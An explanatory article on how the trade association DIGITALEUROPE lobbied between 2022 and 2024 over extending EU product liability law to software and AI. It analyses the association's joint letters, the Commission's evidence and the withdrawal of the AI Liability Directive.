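# DIGITALEUROPE's lobbying on extending the EU Product Liability Directive to software and AI

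## The directive, the 2022 proposal and the association

DIGITALEUROPE is a Brussels trade association for the digital industry. Between 2022 and 2024 it lobbied the EU institutions over a revision of product liability law, which lets people claim compensation when a defective product hurts them or damages their property. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, wanted the law to cover software and AI systems as well as physical goods, and DIGITALEUROPE opposed much of its plan. The negotiations ended in Directive (EU) 2024/2853 ("the new directive"), which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under Council Directive 85/374/EEC ("the 1985 directive"), the EU's first product liability law.

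### How a claim works under the 1985 directive

*Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) makes producers strictly liable, meaning that they pay for damage caused by defects in their products whether or not they were at fault. In the directive, the Council of the European Communities called liability without fault "the sole means of adequately solving the problem" of how to share the risks of modern production between producers and injured people.

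If a phone charger catches fire and burns a kitchen, the owner must still prove that the charger was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. She does not have to prove that the manufacturer skimped on testing or knew of the fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a charger that merely charges slowly is not defective in this sense. The court considers how the maker presented the charger, what uses the maker could reasonably foresee, and when the charger went into circulation. A better model released the following year does not by itself make the old one defective.

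A producer can escape liability by proving one of several defences, two of which bear directly on software. The first applies if the defect probably did not exist when the product was put into circulation. This rule fits software poorly, because producers often keep changing it after the sale. The second, the "development risk" defence, applies if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence from their national law. A producer cannot use its terms of sale to exclude its liability to the injured person.

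Compensation covers death, personal injury and damage to property that the claimant used mainly for private purposes. It does not cover the defective product itself or property damage below €500 (originally 500 ECU, the euro's predecessor), a threshold meant to limit the number of lawsuits. A member state may also cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, at no less than €70 million. The cap matters mainly in mass disasters. The injured person has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. Her rights expire ten years after the producer put the specific item into circulation.

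The 1985 directive applies only to products, which it defines as "all movables", expressly including electricity but not mentioning software. Lawyers argued for decades over whether software counted as a product. De Luca (2023), in *New Product Liability Directive*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, traces the dispute to the word "movable", which many read as limited to tangible goods. On that reading, software is a service or an intangible good and falls outside the law. The doubt was most serious for software supplied on its own, known as standalone software. Someone injured by a robot lawnmower with faulty code can point to the lawnmower as the defective movable, but a patient harmed by a faulty medical app on her own phone has no such object to point to. Her claim could fail before the court considered whether the app was defective.

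### What the Commission proposed in September 2022

A 2018 Commission evaluation judged the 1985 directive effective on the whole. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2022), the evaluation also found that the old definitions fitted software and smart devices poorly, that injured people struggled to prove complex cases involving medicines or AI, and that the €500 threshold excluded small property claims. In its *Questions and answers on the revision of the Product Liability Directive* (2022), the Commission added that the existing rules left it unclear who was liable for a defective software update or machine learning algorithm.

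On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed to settle the argument over scope by listing embedded and standalone software, including AI systems, as a product. The proposal also covered digital manufacturing files, such as the instructions for a 3D printer, and digital services that a product needs to work, such as the navigation service of a self-driving car. It excluded free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so as not to hamper innovation.

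It also proposed to let people claim for more types of damage. Medically recognised harm to psychological health would count as personal injury, and the loss or corruption of data would become a separate type of damage, unless the owner used the data only for professional purposes. The proposal would remove the €500 threshold and the optional €70 million cap. It would also extend the expiry period from ten years to fifteen for injuries that are slow to appear.

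Under the 2022 proposal, manufacturers would be liable for defects that arose after the sale if these came from updates under the manufacturer's control, its failure to fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities, or a system's continued learning. This was a large change for software companies because it removed much of the protection they had under the old defence for later defects.

De Luca describes how the proposed rules on evidence would work. A claimant would first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court could then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court would presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refused, if the product broke mandatory safety requirements, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It would presume the causal link where the damage was of a kind typical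 of the defect, and also where technical or scientific complexity made proof excessively difficult, as it might with an AI system whose workings nobody can readily inspect. The manufacturer could rebut any of these presumptions, or dispute that proof was excessively difficult.

The claimant therefore still formally bore the burden of proof, but how much she had to prove in practice would depend on how readily courts found a claim "plausible" or a difficulty "excessive". The proposal left judges to interpret both terms.

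On the same day, the Commission published a second proposal that is easily confused with the first. The *AI Liability Directive* (2022) dealt with claims under national law that depend mainly on fault. It would have helped claimants prove such claims through disclosure of evidence and its own rebuttable presumptions, without creating any new strict liability. It covered any type of victim and any type of damage that national law recognised.

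The product liability proposal would not have compensated a company that lost money because an AI tool misjudged its customers' creditworthiness, since such a loss involves no injury and no harm to private property or private data. If national law allowed the company to sue the tool's provider for negligence, the proposed AI Liability Directive might have made that negligence easier to prove. The Commission said that the two kinds of claim did not overlap, which is true of their legal basis, but one accident could still give an injured person grounds for both. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive.

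Before either text appeared, the Commission consulted on liability for AI between October 2021 and January 2022 and received 233 responses. Most business respondents thought strict liability was disproportionate. They, and particularly the smaller firms, were more supportive of easing the burden of proof, as long as it did not shift completely to the defendant.

### The route to adoption

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to a directive of this kind. The dates below come from *New Product Liability Directive*, the Parliament's running record of the proposal, and from the text that the European Parliament (2024) adopted at first reading.

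| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 September 2022 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| June 2023 | The Council adopts its common position |
| 9 October 2023 | Parliament's internal market and legal affairs committees adopt their joint report |
| 16 October 2023 | Parliament's plenary confirms the mandate to negotiate |
| 14 December 2023 | Trilogue negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission reach a provisional deal |
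| January 2024 | The member states' ambassadors confirm the deal |
| 12 March 2024 | Parliament votes for the new directive |
| 10 October 2024 | The Council votes for it |
| 23 October 2024 | Parliament and Council sign it |
| 18 November 2024 | Publication in the EU's Official Journal |

Lobbying was most useful in the first fifteen months or so, before the December 2023 deal. The argument over scope narrowed early. According to Parliament's summary, neither its own position nor the Council's removed software from the definition of a product. The Council wanted to extend the expiry period for slow-onset injuries from the proposed fifteen years to twenty, and to let member states keep their choice over the development risk defence. Parliament wanted to exclude data losses worth less than €1,000 and to exempt micro and small software makers wherever another business would be liable for the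 same damage. By the autumn of 2023, the open questions were about exemptions, thresholds and proof.

### DIGITALEUROPE and the dispute over whom it represents

In a statement of 23 February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) said its members were 43 national trade associations and 120 companies, together representing more than 56,000 businesses. Since only 120 companies are direct members, nearly all of those businesses must belong through a national association. DIGITALEUROPE also said that its members develop its policy positions collectively, under "a strict one member, one vote policy", and that every corporate member pays the same fee.

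DIGITALEUROPE's *Approval of budget 2025* (2024), an internal memorandum to members dated a week after the new directive's publication, reports that 137 of 154 members took part in the survey that sets the association's priorities. Staff bonuses depend on how members rate the association's policy impact. The eight top priorities for 2025 included the implementation of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, but not product liability, where the legislative fight was already over. DIGITALEUROPE's *Member Priorities Survey 2025* (2025) still lists both the new directive's implementation and the AI Liability Directive among the issues for members to consider.

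How much DIGITALEUROPE spent on lobbying in these years is harder to establish. The memorandum forecasts an income of €8.29 million for 2024, of which €6.41 million came from membership fees, but that money also paid for work such as digital skills and health projects. The narrower figure is the lobbying budget that organisations declare in the EU Transparency Register, and the published counts that draw on the register fall awkwardly around the negotiations:

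- In 2021 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that track corporate lobbying, reported in *The Lobby Network* (2021) that DIGITALEUROPE declared €1.25 million and 15 lobbyists. No other digital trade association in their ranking came close; the next two declared €500,000 each.
- For 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) gives €113 million for the whole sector, spread over 651 companies and associations, without a separate figure for DIGITALEUROPE.
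- By 2025 the sector's total had reached €151 million and DIGITALEUROPE was among the ten largest spenders, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*.

A place in the top ten suggests a budget well above the 2021 figure, since the tenth-ranked company already declared €1.75 million that year. DIGITALEUROPE's director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, attributed the association's growth to the digitalisation of European industries such as manufacturing, defence and healthcare. All of these budgets are self-declared, and LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) calls the register "riddled with inaccurate data", with some entries implausibly high and others possibly too low. The budgets are useful for little more than rough comparisons of size, and none of them lists spending on product liability separately.

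The campaign groups' main complaint is about whose interests the money serves. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) deals with later proposals on data protection and AI. It lists DIGITALEUROPE's requests under the heading "Big Tech's lobby position" and states that all the Big Tech companies are members of the association. DIGITALEUROPE replied that this "recurring characterisation" was incorrect. It said that large technology companies are a small part of its broad membership and that its advocacy also reflects the concerns of machinery makers, health technology providers and energy operators.

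The two sides disagree less about the facts of membership than their tone suggests. *The Lobby Network* named Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple as members in 2021, along with Bayer and Airbus. If each of the five technology companies has one vote among the 163 members in 2026, together they hold about 3 per cent of the votes. That is a fair answer to the claim that they formally control the association, but a weaker one to the claim that they shape what it asks for, because a company with a large policy team can do far more of the drafting than its single vote implies. DIGITALEUROPE did not say in its reply who drafts its papers.

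The association's members had different stakes in product liability. A machinery maker was already strictly liable for its machines, and might well have welcomed a law that clearly made a software supplier liable too if the supplier's software caused an accident. A company that sold only software faced strict liability that it previously had good grounds to dispute. Disclosure orders and presumptions would have burdened both, so the association could more easily unite its members against the rules on proof than against the inclusion of software.

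## What DIGITALEUROPE said and asked for, 2022 to 2024

DIGITALEUROPE's *New liability rules* (2022), a short statement, appeared on 30 September, two days after the Commission published its two proposals. In it, the association called the existing framework robust and cited the 1985 directive's long life as evidence that it could cope with new technology. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the director-general, said that the law needed only "very minimal updates" and that there was too little evidence for major changes, particularly for AI-specific obligations. She wanted liability rules to stay "technology neutral", meaning that the same rules should apply whatever technology caused the harm. She also said that very few AI lawsuits were under way.

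The statement dealt with both proposals together, but its main argument fits only the AI Liability Directive well, because that proposal contained rules specific to AI. The product liability proposal treated AI systems like any other product, so a supporter of technology-neutral rules could have supported it. DIGITALEUROPE did not say which minimal updates it would accept, or whether it thought standalone software should count as a product.

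The remark about lawsuits could support either side. AI may have injured few people, or injured people may have seen little chance of proving their case under the old rules. The second explanation is close to the Commission's reason for changing those rules.

### The joint letter of October 2023

DIGITALEUROPE's next known statement on the proposal came more than a year later, on 20 October 2023, as the trilogue negotiations were beginning. Its *Product Liability Directive* (2023) is a joint letter calling for "a major rethink". Insurance Europe's *Product Liability Directive* (2023), which announces the same letter, lists all twelve signatories. Besides DIGITALEUROPE and the insurance federation, they included BusinessEurope (the main confederation of European employers) and associations for chambers of commerce, retailers, online shops, drug companies and makers of medical devices and home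 appliances.

Many of the companies behind these groups already faced strict liability for physical goods. That probably explains the order of the letter, which begins with the rules on proof and disclosure and comes to software third. The signatories accepted that the law should keep pace with technology, but argued that the proposal would create a one-sided regime. In their view it would mainly benefit lawyers and litigation funders (investors who pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the compensation). They made these requests:

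| Subject | Request | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Narrow the presumptions significantly, and clarify what a claimant must prove before a court can presume liability | Broad exceptions with undefined terms would in effect reverse the burden of proof and encourage weak claims |
| Disclosure of evidence | Limit orders to what is strictly necessary and proportionate, and let defendants request information from claimants | Claimants could abuse disclosure, expose trade secrets and impose heavy costs before trial |
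| Software | Investigate the effects of including it | It is unclear how to apply the concept of defectiveness to software, and developers face more legal exposure |
| Data loss | Set a threshold, as Parliament had proposed, and clarify what losses qualify for compensation | Liability could be open-ended, raise prices and make some products harder to obtain |

The letter's only reference to a specific provision is in a footnote to the first request, which cites Article 9(4), the presumption for cases where complexity made proof excessively difficult. Under the Commission's version, the claimant still had to show that the product had contributed to her damage, and either that it was likely to be defective or that a defect was a likely cause of the damage. The court would then presume the defect or causal link that she could not prove.

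The signatories objected to this rule's test for which claimants can use the presumption. They called "excessive difficulties" a vague concept that would let claimants succeed systematically without strong evidence. They also objected that Parliament had added the "possibility" of a defect, which in their view lowered what those claimants have to show "to an absolute minimum".

The difference between "likely" and "possible" could decide a case. Suppose a patient injects too much insulin after following a dosing app. An expert puts the chance that the app miscalculated at 30 per cent and thinks it more probable that the patient mistyped a reading. If a court takes "likely" to mean more probable than not, the patient cannot use the presumption under the Commission's wording. Under a test of possibility she probably can, and the manufacturer then has to rebut it. The signatories' complaint about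 "excessive difficulties" is less convincing as worded, because it omits what the Commission's text required a claimant to show besides the difficulty.

The letter's warning that companies would settle weak claims depends on what a case costs before trial. In a hypothetical case, a small software company facing a €15,000 claim might have to spend €40,000 on lawyers and engineers to search its records, separate out its trade secrets and comply with a disclosure order. Unless it could recover that money after winning, it would save by paying the claimant €10,000 at the start, even if it was sure the claim was bad. A generous presumption would add to the pressure to settle by making victory less certain. The signatories gave no figures of their own and named no company that had settled for this reason, though they expected smaller companies to feel the most pressure.

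The proposal to give manufacturers a reciprocal right to request evidence was more practical. The Commission's text gave that right only to claimants. In the insulin case, the manufacturer would want the records on the patient's phone, which might show what she had typed and whether she had installed the latest update. Software makers often need such evidence because a fault may depend on settings or other programs that only the user can see.

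The signatories asked only for "more investigation" of the effects of covering software, and did not ask the negotiators to take it out of the law. A new study could have influenced the text only if the negotiators had waited for it, and they reached a deal eight weeks later. The signatories called the new category of damage to data a significant shift, but asked for a threshold instead of its removal. They did not name a figure, although Parliament's was €1,000. They complained that the proposal removed the old compensation thresholds, but did not specifically ask to restore the €500 minimum or the optional €70 million cap. They made no request about psychological harm, the expiry period or the development risk defence.

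In 2022, DIGITALEUROPE wanted the framework left almost as it was. In its requests of October 2023, a little over a year later, it mostly assumed that the law would include presumptions, disclosure orders and claims for lost data, and sought to limit how far each would go. Its tone did not soften, and it ended the letter by calling for a reassessment of the whole set of "far-reaching measures".

The timing explains much of this shift, since both Parliament and the Council had already accepted software as a product by October 2023. DIGITALEUROPE also had to agree on a text with eleven other associations. It therefore may not have changed its mind about whether software should count as a product.

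DIGITALEUROPE's argument about litigation also changed. In 2022 it cited the small number of AI lawsuits as a reason to leave the rules alone, and in 2023 it cited the prospect of many lawsuits as a reason to restrict the new rules. These positions are consistent, because the first describes litigation under the old rules and the second predicts litigation under the new ones. But the prediction needs separate evidence, because the small number of earlier cases doesn't support it.

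### Letters by other trade groups

Much of the October letter had already appeared in a joint statement of 16 May 2023, *Proposed Product Liability Directive revision may undermine Europe’s competitiveness*. Both contain the same sentence asking for more investigation into software, and they make similar demands on disclosure and the burden of proof. Insurance Europe's *Proposed PLD revision may undermine Europe’s competitiveness* (2023) lists ten signatories of the May statement, not including DIGITALEUROPE. The same ten signed the October letter, joined by DIGITALEUROPE and APPLiA, the home appliance association. DIGITALEUROPE seems to have adopted an existing coalition's arguments, although it may have helped to revise the text.

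The May statement, which DIGITALEUROPE did not sign, went further in places. Its signatories wanted to restore both the upper and lower financial thresholds, objected to compensation for psychological harm, and asked for protection against mass claims backed by litigation funders.

The October letter also does not necessarily reflect a co-signatory's own policy. BusinessEurope, the employers' confederation, co-signed it, but its April 2023 position paper, *Product liability and AI liability directives*, called for extending the law only to embedded software. If AI software did fall under strict liability, BusinessEurope wanted this limited to systems that the AI Act classed as high-risk. It also wanted compensation for material damage only. The October letter includes none of these demands, perhaps because twelve associations from such different industries could not agree on them.

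Technology associations outside this coalition took a harder line and argued it in more detail. In a letter of 24 August 2022, *The upcoming revision of the EU liability framework*, nine of them asked the Commission to leave standalone software out of the definition of a product. They argued that such software cannot physically act on a person or their property, that bugs are an inherent part of software development, and that a program which keeps changing has no fixed state when it goes into circulation. They too wanted a "technology-neutral" definition, but they meant one that was not expanded to include intangible products. DIGITALEUROPE used the term a month later without arguing that intangible products should be left out.

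The letter most easily confused with DIGITALEUROPE's came out six days after it. *The Revision of the Directive on Liability for Defective Products* (2023), dated 26 October, has eight signatories, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe) and DOT Europe, which represents large internet companies. They accepted that software would become a product but wanted the law to cover it only as far as it was essential to the working of a product that contained it or connected to it. They also asked the negotiators to:

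- exclude information, including media files, e-books and mere source code;
- limit data claims, if the negotiators kept them at all, to irreversible losses above €1,000;
- treat a cybersecurity flaw as a defect only if it breached EU or national law;
- end a software maker's liability when the software reached the end of its expected life.

The eight associations proposed that claimants in complex cases should have to show a "strong possibility" of a defect, wording that could be used in a legal text. The twelve signatories of the earlier letter had only criticised Parliament's wording on proof.

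It is unclear whether DIGITALEUROPE signed one further letter. AmCham EU's *Addressing industry concerns on the Product Liability Directive* (2023) announces a letter of 24 May from that association, which represents American companies in Europe, and eight others. On the same day DOT Europe (2023) announced a joint letter, apparently the same one, asking members of the European Parliament not to rush the negotiations. Neither announcement names all the signatories.

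| Date | Joint letter or statement | Signatories | Did DIGITALEUROPE sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2022 | *The upcoming revision of the EU liability framework* | 9 | No |
| 16 May 2023 | *Proposed Product Liability Directive revision may undermine Europe’s competitiveness* | 10 | No |
| 24 May 2023 | Letter announced by AmCham EU | 9 | Unknown |
| 20 October 2023 | Letter published by DIGITALEUROPE | 12 | Yes |
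| 26 October 2023 | *The Revision of the Directive on Liability for Defective Products* | 8 | No |

DIGITALEUROPE and DOT Europe are separate associations, but they shared some members. DOT Europe's 2023 member list included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the same five technology companies that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had named as DIGITALEUROPE members in 2021. Companies that belonged to both could press for detailed exemptions through DOT Europe while DIGITALEUROPE made broader requests alongside insurers and retailers. DIGITALEUROPE's relatively restrained requests are therefore weak evidence of what its largest technology members wanted.

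DIGITALEUROPE does not appear to have published a full position paper of its own on the proposal. In its known requests, it said what the negotiators should narrow or clarify but did not suggest replacement wording for any article. It may have been more precise in private meetings or in replies to the Commission's consultations of 2021 and 2022.

### The campaign against the AI Liability Directive

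By autumn 2024 the product liability negotiations were over, but the AI Liability Directive was still pending. Parliament and the Council had set it aside until they adopted the AI Act, and in July 2024 the European Commission sent them a version updated to match that law. In September a study by Parliament's research service proposed widening the directive to cover general-purpose AI and other software, and turning it into a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state.

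On 5 November 2024, two weeks after Parliament and the Council signed the new product liability directive, Bonefeld-Dahl called the proposed AI Liability Directive "simply not needed". Her main reason, in DIGITALEUROPE's *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024), was that the new product liability directive covered software, including AI. She also said that nobody had produced an example that required extra legislation, and she supported the "many member states" that were questioning the proposal. She wanted the EU to focus on implementing the AI Act and the new product liability directive without harming Europe's young AI industry.

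Other associations made the same case more fully in *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive*, a joint statement of 29 January 2025. Its twelve signatories argued that the EU should test the new Product Liability Directive in practice before adding to it, and feared that the proposed AI Liability Directive would disrupt contracts in which businesses divide up liability among themselves. Four of them had signed the October 2023 letter with DIGITALEUROPE, which did not sign this time. Twelve days earlier, eight digital lobby groups had criticised the proposal as a potentially unnecessary layer of regulation, according to Stieffatre's *Digital lobbies believe AI Act’s “overly complex” implementation risks penalising EU*, which does not name the groups.

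The Commission revealed its plan to withdraw the proposal on 11 February 2025. Its stated reason was "No foreseeable agreement", as quoted by the law firm Reed Smith. The Commission left open whether it would propose something else. Axel Voss, the German conservative leading Parliament's work on the proposal, called the plan a "strategic mistake", as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the decision before Parliament's legal affairs committee in April 2025. She said that member states would have implemented a directive in different ways, and that the EU should fully implement the AI Act before proposing new rules. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, came closer to DIGITALEUROPE's argument, saying that product liability law and national tort law, the general law on compensation for harm, were enough (Kroet, 2025, *EU Tech Commissioner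 defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*). In May, Parliament's internal market committee called for rejection of the proposal, and in October the European Commission formally withdrew it.

DIGITALEUROPE told its members in its 2025 priorities survey that the reported withdrawal was "aligning with DIGITALEUROPE's request". The withdrawal did match the request, but that does not show that the request made a difference, and DIGITALEUROPE was at most one influence among several. Governments already had doubts, as Bonefeld-Dahl had pointed out, and a dozen other associations were asking for the same thing. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) adds that American criticism of EU rules on AI may have influenced the Commission, though the proposal's prospects had been poor before that.

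Consumer and civil society groups responded to the redundancy argument on 7 April 2025. The signatories included the European consumer organisation BEUC, the rights group Article 19 and Mozilla, according to Kroet (2025), in *Commission should work on new AI Liability rules, civil society groups say*. Mozilla was also listed as a member in 2023 of DOT Europe, which had signed the January call for withdrawal.

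In their *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), the groups identified two gaps in the new directive. It did not allow claims against a business or public body that only used another company's AI system, or claims for harms such as discrimination. They gave the example of a consumer who suffers discrimination, but no injury or property damage, from an AI system that her insurer uses but did not make. The groups also disputed that liability rules burden companies in the same way as the AI Act, arguing that these rules apply only after harm has occurred and impose no requirements before a product goes on sale.

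They thought the proposal that the Commission had abandoned needed improvement, and they wanted its replacement to include liability without fault, which the original did not. Under the original, the insurer's customer would still have needed a valid claim under national law.

DIGITALEUROPE's positions on the two laws are consistent, since an association can oppose a law and, once it has passed, reasonably argue that a second one is redundant. But DIGITALEUROPE already opposed separate AI rules in September 2022, when it also wanted the 1985 directive left almost unchanged, so the expansion of product liability cannot have caused that opposition.

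DIGITALEUROPE's case for dropping the AI Liability Directive was strongest if the new Product Liability Directive gave people harmed by AI a realistic way to win compensation. Yet it had spent the negotiations trying to narrow the presumptions and disclosure rules that would help them do so. Even the broadest version of those rules would not have helped the insurer's customer. In cases like hers, DIGITALEUROPE had to rely on its other claim, that nobody had shown an example where existing law fell short.

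## The evidence for and against its objections

### Whether the 1985 directive worked well

Some official evidence supported DIGITALEUROPE's claim in 2022 that the old framework was robust. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), published with the proposal, draws on a 2018 evaluation of the 1985 directive. The evaluators found 798 court cases between 2000 and 2016, and claimants won 476 of them, about 60 per cent. More than 85 per cent of respondents to their consultation thought that the directive benefited consumers and producers.

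The evidence from failed claims is less favourable. Lack of proof accounted for 53 per cent of rejections. If that share applies to the 322 cases claimants lost, about 170 cases, or roughly one in five of the total, failed for this reason. Some of those products were presumably not defective, so the figure does not show how often the law denied compensation to someone who deserved it. The development risk defence accounted for only 4 per cent of rejections.

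In *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, a paper for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, Bauer and Sisto (2023) complained that the Commission had not explained why courts rejected claims. The 53 per cent figure is at least part of an explanation. They pointed out, more convincingly, that problems of evidence arose mainly in medical and pharmaceutical cases, which weakens the figure as an argument for changing the rules on software.

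The directive also worked differently across member states. Seven subtracted €500 from every award for property damage, so a person with €800 of damage received €300 there and the full €800 in most other countries. The consumer organisation BEUC argued that the €500 threshold left people with small losses without an effective remedy.

On product liability, the consultation of 2021–22 drew 291 responses, 110 of them from companies and business associations. The European Commission reported a wide gap between the two sides:

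| Statement | Consumer groups, NGOs and citizens | Businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Technical complexity makes liability hard to prove, to a large or very large extent | 97% | 45% |
| Producers should be liable for failing to provide security updates | 93% | 31% |
| Producers should be liable for damage to data | 87% | 18% |
| The €500 threshold is at least a moderate obstacle to claims | 78% (all non-business respondents) | 16% |

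The respondents chose to take part, and more than a third were from Germany, so the percentages do not measure public opinion. Still, almost half of the businesses saw serious difficulties of proof with complex products.

DIGITALEUROPE was among the respondents that asked for guidance on the existing directive instead of a new law. The Commission had already set up an expert group in 2018 to help write such guidance, but its members could not agree on how far the directive covered software, how to treat updates, or how freely courts could use presumptions. The group's failure is good evidence that legislators needed to settle the matter, although they could have done so by leaving standalone software out of the directive.

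### What the small number of lawsuits can prove

The 2018 evaluation found only one case involving new digital technology. The European Commission took this partly as a sign that the directive was poorly suited to such products. Bauer and Sisto concluded instead that there were no real-world liability problems serious enough to justify a broad extension of strict liability. Bonefeld-Dahl relied on similar reasoning when she remarked on the small number of AI lawsuits.

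Choosing between these readings would require knowing how many people defective software has injured, and nobody collects that number. The European Injury Database records that a person fell off a ladder, but not whether the ladder was defective. Court records also miss most disputes. The Commission estimated that 1,255 to 3,165 product liability claims a year are settled, while 209 to 452 reach court. Settlements are usually confidential, so a company could have paid several people injured by its AI system without any public record.

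There is some evidence that claims were too hard to bring. Austria and Belgium interpreted the 1985 directive as covering only tangible items, which ruled out claims over standalone software. In the consultation, 50 members of the public reported damage from a defective product, and only 15 had sought compensation. The consultation evidence is weak because 16 of the 50 complained about the same medicine in the same country, and the Commission did not report why the other 35 had made no claim.

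But the Commission also accepted that most standalone software rarely causes physical injury, so even a law that was easy to use might have led to few cases. On its own, the low number of cases supports DIGITALEUROPE's position only if one assumes that injured people could sue.

### Whether easing the burden of proof reverses it

Bauer and Sisto called the proposed presumptions a "de facto reversal" of the burden of proof, much as the signatories of the October 2023 letter did. The European Commission had compared easing the burden in this way with reversing it, and rejected a reversal, under which a manufacturer would have had to prove that its product was not defective and had not caused the harm. It expected a reversal to raise successful claims by 12 per cent for all products. Easing the burden would raise them by 7 per cent, and only for complex products, which made up about a fifth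 of the industry in its model. These percentages were expert assumptions, but they show that the Commission expected the two approaches to have very different effects.

Consumer groups also thought the approaches were not equivalent. BEUC wanted a full reversal of the burden of proof for complex products, and consumer and patient representatives told a Commission workshop in December 2021 that presumptions would not help people enough. An association of French victims of pharmaceutical harm added that presumptions would not make technical experts cheaper.

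Courts also had similar powers already. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pacemaker could count as defective because others from the same production series were. In a 2017 case about a vaccine and multiple sclerosis, it accepted that national courts could presume a causal link from sufficiently strong facts without conclusive scientific proof. The Commission's contractors examined 24 member states and found that all but Czechia had some rules on disclosing documents in court.

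BusinessEurope cited the courts' existing powers as a reason to leave the matter to them. This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim of a reversal in the October letter, which it also signed. The proposal could still change outcomes, because all judges would have to apply, once its conditions were met, a rule that had previously been a power some of them used cautiously.

The best argument for calling this a reversal concerns software. Bauer and Sisto pointed out that outsiders can rarely inspect a developer's code, so courts might find proof excessively difficult in almost every case against a software developer. The exception for complex cases would then become the normal rule for the software industry. Claimants would still have had to show that a defect or causal link was likely. If judges set that requirement low, the result could come close to a reversal for AI developers, but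 not for makers of simpler products.

### Whether the defect test suits software

The October letter did not explain why defectiveness would be hard to apply to software. Bauer and Sisto repeated the technology associations' August 2022 arguments about bugs and the lack of physical contact. They added that bugs are easy to fix remotely and that the developer of a general-purpose program cannot foresee all its uses.

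A bug counts as a defect only if it makes the software unsafe, which weakens the objection about bugs. The European Commission gave two examples of unsafe standalone software: a medical smartwatch app that fails to warn of an irregular heartbeat, and a program that makes a computer's battery overheat. The Commission also replied that makers of any component, physical or not, cannot control how others use it. The limit to reasonably foreseeable use should protect a spreadsheet developer if a hospital uses the spreadsheet to run a ventilator.

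Some manufacturers wanted software suppliers to share their liability. Associations of car makers, car-parts suppliers and home appliance makers told the Commission that it was unfair to impose strict liability on hardware alone. They argued that liability should fall on whoever can best reduce the risk, a principle for which the Commission cites the legal scholar Gerhard Wagner. The software industry answered that a hardware maker could recover its losses from the supplier by contract, but hardware makers said that suppliers often insisted on excluding that liability. One of these associations, APPLiA, later signed the October letter, which requested more investigation into software.

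A more difficult problem is what a court should compare the software with. If one kettle in a thousand leaves the factory with a cracked handle, the court can compare it with the other 999. But copies of the same version of a program are normally identical, so the court has to ask whether the developer should have designed it differently, which is close to the question in a negligence case.

Suppose an AI system that reads medical scans misses two tumours in every hundred. A patient whose tumour it missed cannot prove the system defective just by pointing to the error, since people may not be entitled to expect perfection. She would probably need to show that radiologists or rival systems miss fewer, or that a safer design was feasible. In such a case, strict liability differs little from fault liability.

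The difference is much clearer with an ordinary coding error. If an insulin app doubles a dose whenever its user changes time zone, the developer may be able to defend a negligence claim by showing that it hired competent engineers and tested the app carefully. That would not help it against a product liability claim, because the app is plainly less safe than people are entitled to expect. The objection is therefore stronger for AI systems that make occasional statistical errors than for most other software.

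The expert group on new technologies and the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and legal scholars, saw a different mismatch between the rules and software. The development risk defence depended on what was known when a product was released, even if the maker still controlled it and could fix defects discovered later. This was a reason to adapt the rules to software rather than exempt it.

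### Whether costs and litigation would rise

The European Commission expected costs to rise, but only slightly. It estimated that its preferred package would add between €18.7 million and €37.4 million a year to insurance premiums across the EU. A summary table in the main text gives a much lower range, €4.35 million to €8.69 million, because it omits the changes to proof and time limits. The calculation had three steps:

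1. The Commission put total premiums for product liability insurance in the EU at €33.38 billion in 2021.
2. It assumed that only 1 to 2 per cent of this sum, or €333 million to €667 million, paid for the risk of strict liability under the 1985 directive.
3. It applied percentage increases to that smaller sum. Software developers' premiums would rise by 10 per cent because the law would cover safety-relevant software. Easier proof would add 4 per cent for makers of complex products, and looser limits on claims would add about 3.5 per cent for everyone.

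The second step makes a large difference, since the annual cost would be about €1.9 billion if the same increases applied to the whole €33.38 billion. The method is also poorly suited to software companies. A developer that the old law barely covered probably paid very little for strict liability risk, so adding 10 per cent to that sum is a poor way to estimate the cost of insuring a new risk.

The percentages came from interviews with experts, and nobody challenged them at a workshop for interested groups. The Commission left out compensation that uninsured companies would pay from their own funds, although 31 per cent of small producers had no liability insurance, compared with 15 per cent of larger ones. It estimated that injured people would receive between €0.34 million and €65.67 million a year in extra compensation, a range too wide to be of much use. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board,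 which reviews the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, asked it to explain these uncertainties more clearly.

Bauer and Sisto were therefore right that the costs could be higher than the Commission estimated. They noted that its estimate left out the removal of the optional €70 million cap and software developed outside the IT sector, for example by carmakers. They also wrote that the Commission had ignored digital services connected to products. This is not quite right, because the Commission included these services in the options it compared, though it gave no separate estimate for them.

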